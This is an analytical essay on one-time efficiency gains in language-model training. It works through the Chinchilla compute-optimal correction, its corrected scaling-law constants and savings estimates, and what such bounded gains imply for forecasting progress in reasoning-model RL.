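# One-time efficiency gains in machine learning: Chinchilla rebalancing, GPUs and instruction tuning as precedents for reasoning RL

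## What makes an efficiency gain one-time?

An efficiency gain in machine learning lets a developer get the same performance from less computation, or more performance from the same computation. Some of the best-known gains came when developers gave more of their budget to an input they had given too little, which sped up progress. That input was graphics processors around 2012, instruction data in 2021 and 2022, and training data in 2022, when the Chinchilla results showed that language models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. A gain of this kind is one-time if its size is limited and it stops adding to the rate of progress once developers have collected it.

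The question has come up again with reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models improved quickly, and the computation used to train them to reason grew even faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, inferred in 2025 from an OpenAI chart that the company had used ten times as much computation for the reasoning training of o3 as for that of o1, released four months earlier. Total training computation at the leading developers was growing only about fourfold a year. Reasoning training can grow faster than the total while it is a small part of it, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI expected the two growth rates to converge, perhaps within a year, and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow at that point.

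Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the end of one such gain must be visible in the overall trend. It argues that companies constantly move effort from one area to another, so the long-run trend already includes the results of these moves and would have slowed without them. Both sides can accept that the gain from reasoning training has a limit, but they disagree about what happens to the trend afterwards.

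### Compute, training stages and measures

A language model is a large mathematical function. Developers set its adjustable numbers, called parameters, by training it on text split into short pieces called tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and a common rule of thumb estimates it as six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI used this rule to estimate that the reinforcement learning stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (6 × 14 billion parameters × about 460 million tokens).

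An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so fourfold growth in a year is about 0.6 orders of magnitude, and tenfold growth every four months is three orders of magnitude a year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the growth in OpenAI's pretraining from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at a factor of 1,000,000, or six orders of magnitude.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that. It includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of following instructions or human preferences about how the model follows them, and reasoning RL, which uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct solutions reached through a written chain of thought. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning RL used less than 0.01% as much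 compute as pretraining for Phi-4 and about 20% as much for R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Parity is the point at which reasoning RL uses about as much compute as pretraining. The catch-up phase is the period before parity, when spending on the neglected input, here reasoning RL, grows faster than the whole budget.

Comparing a new training method with a bigger budget requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, supplied one, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), with a four-step recipe:

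1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, without the new method, and measure its performance.
2. Train one with the same compute and the new method, and measure that.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would reach the better result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A method has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 if a model trained with it performs as well as a model trained without it on five times the compute. Developers often find gains of about 1.2, occasionally 2 and rarely 10, according to an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that Josephson (2025) cites in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*

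The size of an efficiency gain depends on the benchmark used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training on carefully cleaned scientific text was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. For reasoning models, Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT series. It used the curve to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a range of 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate near 10, and longer thinking when answering contributed about as much to the gain as the training did. Reasoning models showed barely any improvement on a creative-writing benchmark. A factor of ten is therefore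 a fair working estimate for early reasoning models on mathematics and science, but not for language models in general.

Two other measures track capability over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into a single score. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would need for it (the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Analysts usually plot the logarithm of the time horizon, so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives, with some theoretical assumptions, that growth in time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute, since both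 grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If that holds, an efficiency gain measured in equivalent compute translates directly into a gain in time horizon.

### The arithmetic of a bounded gain

Suppose the logarithm of capability, measured in equivalent compute, grows at a background rate of g per year, and a one-time gain adds a total of Δ to it, spread evenly over T years. Growth is then g + Δ/T per year during those T years and g afterward. The logarithm stays Δ above the old trend line, a lead equivalent to Δ/g years of ordinary progress.

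Suppose background growth is one order of magnitude a year and the one-time gain is tenfold, so Δ is also one. If the gain arrives over three months, progress runs at five times the normal rate for that quarter. Spread over one year, the gain doubles the rate, and over two years it raises the rate to one and a half times normal. In every case the field ends up permanently one year ahead of the background trend, so a very steep stretch of the curve may only mean that developers collected the gain quickly.

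Historians of technology have used the same conversion into years. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, explains it with an invented example. A record has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, it jumps to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the new record is 95 years early.

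After the gain has arrived the curve can go three ways. In a level shift, progress continues at the old rate, on a line parallel to the old one and above it. In a pulled-forward gain, a slower spell follows until the old line catches up. In a lasting rate change, progress stays faster than before even though the initial jump is over. With the numbers from the example, and some arbitrary ones for the later years, capability in orders of magnitude looks like this:

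| Years since the gain began | Old trend line | Level shift | Pulled-forward gain | Lasting rate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |

The columns are indistinguishable at the end of the first year. The table also shows that the common forecast that progress "reverts to trend" is ambiguous. It may mean that the slope returns to its old value, which is a level shift and leaves the field permanently a year ahead, or that capability returns to the old line, so that the gain is gone by year three. Two forecasters who both use the phrase can therefore differ by a full year on when a given capability will arrive.

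A gain is pulled forward, rather than a level shift, if it used up something that later progress needed. A burst of spending may do this, but a better method does not. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered this as one explanation for the strong results of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. He suggested that the company may have raised training compute by an unusually large amount in one round, bringing future capabilities forward at a pace it cannot keep up. If the slowdown after a pulled-forward gain lasts S years, growth during it is g − Δ/S. In the table S is two years, so the rate falls from 1 to 0.5.

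Progress can speed up after a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found several technologies in which a jump and a faster rate of progress came close together. In 1987 a new material beat the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress, and around that time the record began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years shortly after it. These cases are weak evidence of how often jumps and faster progress occur together, because the investigators looked for technologies likely to have jumps.

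A single invention can produce a lasting rate change without further ideas if its value grows with scale. Josephson and his colleagues found that the largest historical advances were of this type. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gave little at small scale and perhaps a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. (Their own tests used a model of only 165 million parameters, so the large-scale figures come from the literature.) If a method's CEG doubles with every tenfold increase in training compute, each tenfold increase brings an extra 0.3 orders of magnitude of capability. At fourfold compute growth a year, this adds about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year for as long as the scaling lasts, whereas a gain with a constant CEG would add nothing after its first appearance.

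### A corrected ratio or a new input

Whether a gain has a limit depends a lot on its source. One source is a badly set ratio between inputs that developers already use. With compute fixed, a larger model has to learn from fewer tokens, and some split between model size and tokens gives the lowest prediction error. Developers who have strayed from that split gain by moving back to it, but once they reach it, changing the ratio gives no further gain. Near the best split, small changes to the ratio make almost no difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the Chinchilla correction as the repair of one mistaken setting in a field that otherwise had its settings about right.

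Some gains come from adding an input that training did not use before. In January 2025, Amodei distinguished gains that shift the existing curve from the rarer occasions when a new type of scaling is added to the training process, such as reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Like a corrected ratio, a new input has a catch-up phase with a definite end, but developers can keep increasing it along with everything else after it reaches parity.

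Suppose that every tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds one unit of capability and every tenfold increase in reasoning RL compute adds an illustrative 0.2. If pretraining compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, capability grows by 0.6 units a year before reasoning RL exists. While RL compute grows by three orders of magnitude a year, it adds another 0.6 units, doubling the rate to 1.2. Once RL compute reaches parity with pretraining compute, both grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and capability grows by 0.72 units. Most of the acceleration disappears, but capability still grows 20% faster than it did before reasoning RL. Epoch AI's argument establishes fairly well that the catch-up phase will end, but this does not by itself imply a full return to the old rate.

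How much remains after parity depends on the returns to RL and whether they hold up. Epoch AI noted that the curves published by OpenAI and DeepSeek look roughly log-linear, which fits the model, but that suitable training problems could run short. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord calculated from OpenAI's data that RL training compute typically has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. He thinks returns this weak will soon make further RL scale-ups impractical. If he is right, almost nothing remains after parity, and reasoning RL produces very nearly a pure level shift.

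### The evidence each outcome needs

Medical statisticians have a standard tool for this kind of question, the interrupted time series. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (the version with 190 published series) writes it as

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T₀)Dₜ + εₜ

where Y is the outcome, T₀ the date of the interruption, D a switch that is 0 before that date and 1 after it, and ε noise.

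Here β₁ is the old rate, β₂ is the jump and β₃ is the change in slope. A level shift has a positive β₂ and a β₃ of zero. A lasting rate change has a positive β₃. A pulled-forward gain has a positive β₂ and a negative β₃, so the curve returns to the old line after β₂/(−β₃) years. With the table's values, this takes 1/0.5 = 2 years.

The formula assumes that the jump happens on one date, but gains in machine learning arrive over months or years. If all the later data come from the catch-up phase, the fitted β₃ is Δ/T, and a level shift looks like a lasting rate change. *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* allows analysts to fix β₂ or β₃ at zero where the expected effect justifies it, but analysts who fix β₃ at zero assume, perhaps by accident, that the rate did not change. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the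 evaluation of public health interventions*, call it essential to propose the shape of the effect in advance and note that researchers often skip this step.

Identifying any of the three outcomes therefore requires measuring the rate before the gain, during it and well after it. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* notes that estimating a slope takes at least two measurements on each side, and AI Impacts generally waited for a third point before recognising a new, faster trend. Noisy measurements require more data. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the ECI scores of o1-mini and o1 are about five and three points wide, while the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 for non-reasoning models. At a difference of eight points a year, two trends take roughly four to eight months to separate by the width of one of these intervals.

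The evidence from AI is weak in a different way for each of the three periods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and found both a jump and a change of slope on three of four metrics. On the fourth, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break confidently. Its main test was how well each curve predicted results up to six months ahead, but a catch-up phase can easily last longer than that. The period after the gain may be the hardest to observe, because the available tests become too easy. METR (2026) reported that models had nearly saturated even its expanded set of tasks, and that measuring stronger models would require longer ones.

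## How much did compute-optimal training gain, and why was the gain bounded?

With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, proposed the first widely used rule for this choice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. They found that the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73, and the amount of training text only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens.

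Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, write that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same number. Microsoft and Nvidia trained the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on 270 billion tokens. Over about two years, the largest models tripled in size while the amount of training text shrank slightly.

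Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a problem with their rule. By their own equations, data must grow as C^0.54 to avoid overfitting, and that exponent is twice the one in their rule. They calculated that the data needed would exceed the amount their rule prescribed beyond about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and that their scaling laws must break down at or before that point. MT-NLG was trained with almost exactly that much compute.

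### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, returned to the question at DeepMind with larger models and over 400 training runs. They estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes, from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths each. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked out the run with the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
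2. They fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. The loss formed a valley, and a parabola fitted to it gave the best size for that budget. This time the exponent was 0.49.
3. They fitted a single formula for loss, as a function of parameters and tokens, to all the final results. It gave an exponent of 0.46.

All three methods imply that parameters and tokens should grow about equally as compute increases. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model roughly three times larger and train it on roughly three times as much text. For Gopher's compute budget, the estimated optimum was 40 to 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's size or less.

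DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. The smaller model won almost everywhere:

| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
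| Natural Questions (factual recall, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in only four MMLU subjects and on only four BIG-bench tasks. It also beat MT-NLG on three of the four common-sense benchmarks for which both models had scores, though MT-NLG had more than seven times as many parameters.

Some of the improvement had other causes. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a newer optimiser, AdamW, which lowered the loss by itself, and slightly changed how it split text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen test material, so they put less weight on the pure language-modelling results. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale. The benchmark table is good evidence that the old ratio was wrong, but it isn't enough to work out how much compute the correction was worth,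 which requires a formula for the loss.

### Why Kaplan's exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues because of the learning rate schedule, but two studies in 2024 found that it accounts for little of the difference. The learning rate controls how much a model changes at each step of training, and developers usually lower it as training proceeds. The explanation was plausible because Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, so a loss recorded partway through was worse than it would have been in a run planned to stop there.

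Porian and colleagues first reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one choice at a time, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88. (The published 0.73 already includes an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates.) On a dataset of web text called RefinedWeb, the exponent fell like this:

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
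|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices | 0.835 |
| Also count the cost of the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to the length of the run | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 |

Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer, which turns a model's internal state into predictions over the whole vocabulary, out of their count of training compute. They therefore undercounted by roughly 10% for the larger models in this range and roughly 90% for the smallest, because the layer makes up a larger share of a smaller model.

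Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used 1.57 billion tokens of it for every model. A small model on a small budget should have finished training before the warmup ended, so it needed extra tokens to get through it. This inflated the best number of tokens for small budgets and made the need for data appear to grow slowly as budgets increased.

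Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, assumed that Chinchilla's law was true and calculated the exponent a researcher would have found by studying only models of Kaplan's sizes and leaving out embedding parameters, the tables that represent vocabulary and word positions. They got 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of Chinchilla's constants they used. They also trained five very small models. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

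The two studies weigh the causes of the error differently, and Pearce and Song do not identify the warmup problem. In both studies, the distortions were worst in small models. The rule was roughly right at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested but went wrong when developers extended it to models a hundred times larger.

### Deriving the best split

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in their third method gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

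L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. Since training takes C ≈ 6ND operations, a developer with fixed C who picks N has also picked D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

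A larger N shrinks the first penalty and raises the second. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, moving 1% of the budget from parameters to tokens gains exactly as much as it loses. Solving for N and D gives

N* = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D* = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale.

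The constants Hoffmann and colleagues published for this formula were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that these constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 and the first two methods supported 20. The published confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also far too narrow, since an interval that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs.

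Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data by reading the positions and colours of points in one of the original paper's charts. Their fit to 240 of those points was much better than the original fit. One of the original paper's lead authors then confirmed the main cause of the difference. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers made it stop too early. The published text also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the fit worse.

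The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.513, and the best number of tokens as C^0.487. At Chinchilla's training compute, which is 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, the optimum is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. This is very close to the 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens that DeepMind used.

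These numbers are somewhat uncertain. The standard error of the coefficient B is more than half its value, although the exponent for model size is known to within about 0.02. In Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blogger who had long worked on extracting data from charts reported errors in the replication's data extraction.

### Flat near the optimum, steep far from it

Suppose a developer builds a model k times larger than the optimum and pays for it by cutting the training text by the same factor. Near the optimum the two effects cancel, and what remains grows with the square of ln k. With the corrected constants, the factor W by which the developer overspends on compute is approximately

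ln W ≈ ((α + β)/2)(ln k)² ≈ 0.36(ln k)²

The exact values are:

| Model size relative to the optimum | Tokens per parameter | Rise in the part of the loss above E | Compute overspent (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 13 | 0.3% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 5 | 3% | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 13% | 1.94 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 29% | 4.2 |

A model twice the compute-optimal size wastes less than a fifth of its compute budget, and one that is 25% too large wastes almost nothing. Kaplan and colleagues had also found that models somewhat larger or smaller than optimal needed little additional compute. Even a fourfold error in model size raises the reducible loss by only 13%. Offsetting that increase takes nearly twice the compute, because even with perfect allocation the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.178), so doubling the budget removes only about 12% of it.

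The gain was bounded because moving to the best ratio of training tokens to parameters can only recover the factor W. Chinchilla had already recovered nearly all of it. By the corrected formula, training at exactly the best ratio would have reduced Chinchilla's training compute by less than 0.1%.

This bound applies to the loss for a given training budget. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now often train them on more data than is compute-optimal to get that benefit.

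### What GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG could have saved

The corrected formula makes it possible to ask how much compute a well-proportioned model would have needed to match each of the old ones. Gopher works as an example:

1. Its size penalty is 482.01/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.3478 = 0.050.
2. Its data penalty is 2085.43/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.3658 = 0.132. Together they put Gopher 0.182 above the irreducible loss.
3. An optimal model with compute C is 1,968 × (C/6)^(−0.1783) above it. (The factor 1,968 comes from putting N* and D* back into the formula.)
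4. Setting this equal to 0.182 gives C = 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher used 5.0 × 10²³ by the 6ND rule, twice as much.

The data penalty was more than two and a half times the size penalty, so DeepMind had bought a great deal of the input that was no longer holding the model back. The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Compute used (FLOP) | Compute an optimal model needs (FLOP) | Optimal model with the same loss | Saving |
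|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.92 × 10²³ | 41 billion parameters, 780 billion tokens | 1.64× |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 5.04 × 10²³ | 2.51 × 10²³ | 47 billion parameters, 890 billion tokens | 2.01× |
| MT-NLG | 0.5 | 8.59 × 10²³ | 2.91 × 10²³ | 51 billion parameters, 950 billion tokens | 2.95× |

MT-NLG used 70% more compute than Gopher, and the formula puts its loss only 0.005 lower.

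The original constants from Hoffmann and colleagues give savings of about 2.4, 3.1 and 4.9, so correcting the fit cut the estimated gain by roughly a third. Older sources may therefore quote larger figures.

The MT-NLG row is the least certain. The formula was fitted to models with no more than about 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues also left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because those runs had much higher losses than the formula predicts. MT-NLG's ratio was close to that range, so its real waste may have been greater than threefold.

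The shape of Chinchilla's formula is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a rival law on several sets of training runs. On one set, the two were about equally accurate at far extrapolation when fitted to the full grid of runs, but Chinchilla's formula had about six times the rival's error when both were fitted to an L-shaped part of the grid.

### Waste that grows with scale

The saving rises down the table because the developers used most of their additional compute to add parameters. Following Kaplan's rule exactly has the same effect. Model size under the rule grows as C^0.73, while the best size grows as C^0.513, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of the model's size to the best size by 1.65. The excess compute grows faster than this error in size, because the penalty is small near the best size and rises steeply further away.

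With the corrected constants, Kaplan's rule and the true optimum agree at about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A developer who follows the rule beyond that point uses 9% more compute than necessary after one tenfold increase in compute, 42% more after two, 2.2 times as much as necessary after three and 3.8 times as much after four. The correction's CEG therefore depends on the size of the run. The gain is still bounded at each size, and the larger values at larger scales measure how inefficient Kaplan's rule would have become.

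Keeping the amount of text fixed is worse than following Kaplan's rule. On 300 billion tokens, the data penalty stays at 0.132 however large the model is. Matching Chinchilla's loss on that much text would take a model of 2.2 trillion parameters and 6.7 times Chinchilla's compute. No model trained on 300 billion tokens could match the loss of an optimal model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 2.6 times Chinchilla's compute.

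The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is based on how much compute the old method would need to match the new one, so it depends heavily on what counts as the old method. If developers had kept Gopher's ratio of tokens to parameters and scaled both up, they would have needed 2.0 times Chinchilla's compute to match it. The figure of 6.7 applies only if developers enlarge the model without ever adding text. Real developers would surely have noticed at some point that larger models had stopped helping, so 6.7 is better read as the result of persisting in the mistake than as the size of the gain.

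### Estimates from 1.6 to 3.7

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated the gain from this rebalancing at 3.7 times. They calculated it for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they give as typical of notable models in 2023. That is about 1/24 of GPT-3's training compute. The waste should be smaller at a smaller scale, so their higher estimate needs explaining.

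Part of the difference is that Gundlach and colleagues used the original constants, rounded. Putting the corrected constants into the same calculation lowers the gain from 3.7 to about 2.3.

The rest comes from assuming that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the rule gives a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, or less than one token per parameter. A developer who used GPT-3's ratio instead would have used about 1.7 times as much compute as necessary at that scale.

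GPT-3 was also far from Kaplan's rule, which gives 513 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens for its compute. OpenAI built a model a third of that size and trained it on three times as much text. By the corrected formula, the model Kaplan's rule called for would have used 5.4 times as much compute as it needed, compared with 1.64 times for the real GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues had remarked in 2020 that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than is most efficient. They described this habit as a small inefficiency, but it prevented most of the waste that their rule would have caused across the field.

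An informal estimate of 1.6 to 2, which also uses a corrected version of the law, matches the GPT-3 and Gopher rows. It better reflects what the leading developers gained, although MT-NLG was a bad case at about 3. The 3.7 figure assumes hypothetical developers who followed the rule. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that for many models nobody knows which recipe the developers used.

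### The gain in months

A saving of this kind puts the field ahead by the time ordinary progress would have taken to deliver the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues cite two growth rates that can serve as the yardstick. The training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and an earlier estimate has the efficiency of language-model training improving 2.83-fold a year. If both contribute to ordinary progress, they multiply to about 11.6-fold a year. The lead in months is 12 × ln(gain)/ln(yearly growth):

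| Gain | At compute growth alone | At efficiency growth alone | At both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64× (GPT-3) | 4.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 2.01× (Gopher) | 5.9 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| 2.95× (MT-NLG) | 9.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| 3.7× (Kaplan's rule, original constants) | 11.1 | 15.1 | 6.4 |

The last column is the closest to the background rate g in the arithmetic of a bounded gain, because developers were adding compute and improving their methods at the same time. It probably understates the lead a little, since the efficiency estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and may already include some of Chinchilla's own gain. For a developer in Gopher's position, three to six months is a reasonable range for the lead.

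The jump looked larger on benchmarks. Forecasters surveyed in 2021 expected the best MMLU score to rise 6.3 points in a year, from 57.1% in June 2022 to 63.4% in June 2023. At that pace, Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead over Gopher equalled more than 14 months of progress. But the forecasters' pace was too slow, since Gopher had already beaten their 2022 forecast before DeepMind changed the ratio of parameters to training tokens. Chinchilla's lead also includes the effect of a better optimiser.

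## Did language models return to their earlier pace after Chinchilla?

The Chinchilla correction put a developer with a model like Gopher roughly three to six months ahead. To tell whether the field kept that lead, lost it or began to improve faster, we need to compare the pace of improvement before and after March 2022, when DeepMind published the result.

### The eight-month halving time

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of the long-run pace. The researchers gathered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and could use the 231 whose size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on one of three old collections of test text were known.

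They started from the Chinchilla formula for loss and let better methods stretch both inputs over time:

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A model from a later year behaves as if it had more parameters and more text than it has. Since compute is about 6ND, the two rates, a and b, add together, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

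The estimated halving time was about eight months, equivalent to the 2.83-fold yearly improvement used above to convert Chinchilla's gain into months. The 90% interval in the final version of the paper is about 2 to 22 months, or a yearly improvement of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. As a cruder check, Ho and colleagues compared two earlier models with later ones that matched their loss, and got halving times of about 12 and 17 months.

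They also tested for a change of pace by comparing the years before and after each cutoff from 2016 to 2020, all before Chinchilla. Only the 2017 cutoff stood out, and they warn that the test could easily miss a modest change.

A later cutoff would not have helped much, because the method is nearly blind to this particular correction. The formula already contains the real N and D of every model. If a developer moves from one token per parameter to twenty and changes nothing else, the formula predicts the lower loss from the new N and D, and the time trend has nothing left to explain. (Some of the gain could still leak into the trend, since the fitted exponents differ from Chinchilla's.)

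Ho and colleagues therefore calculated Chinchilla's gain separately. Their preprint estimated it at 2 to 4 times, but the final version lowered this to 1.25 times at GPT-2's scale and 1.6 times at the scale of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. On a logarithmic scale, a 1.6-fold gain is about 5% of the 22,000-fold improvement they estimate for the whole period, compared with the 23% they attribute to the transformer. A step that small would be hard to find in a trend this uncertain, even with a method that could detect it.

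### Faster estimates after 2022

Two analyses from December 2025 cover the later years, and both give a faster pace.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the scale behind the ECI. It placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, the paper used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe, so the differences between them show how much capability additional compute adds. The paper attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods.

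MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead examines how fast the compute needed to match a given capability falls once some model has reached it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on AI risk.) For each of a series of capability levels, the analysis tracks over time which model reaches that level with the least compute.

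| Estimate | Years | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues: loss after pretraining | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues: most capable models | to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues: most efficient models | to 2025 | 9× | 3–40× |
| MIRI: catching up with a known capability | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |

The MIRI range is the author's forecast for the following year, centred on 20×.

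I don't think the third column of the table shows an acceleration. The first row measures only pretraining, while the others include post-training. Developers who are catching up can also train on the outputs of a more capable model, which developers at the frontier can't do. The results also depend heavily on which models are used as the reference. For the most capable models, the middle estimate is 4× with the Llama 2 family as the reference and 20× with Llama 3.1. In the MIRI analysis, the figure for a single capability level ranges from 2× to almost 30,000×.

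A critic in the discussion of that analysis suspected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had supposedly used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods. When the author excluded both models, the figures changed from 16× and 57× to 16× and 44×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic also raised an objection that is harder to answer: later models are more likely to reason at length before answering, so their low training compute leaves out the extra compute needed to run them.

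The newer estimates provide some evidence against a slowdown. If Chinchilla had only brought progress forward, progress in the years after it should have been slower than the long-run trend, but none of the central estimates is below that trend. The evidence is weak because the range for the most capable models extends down to no improvement.

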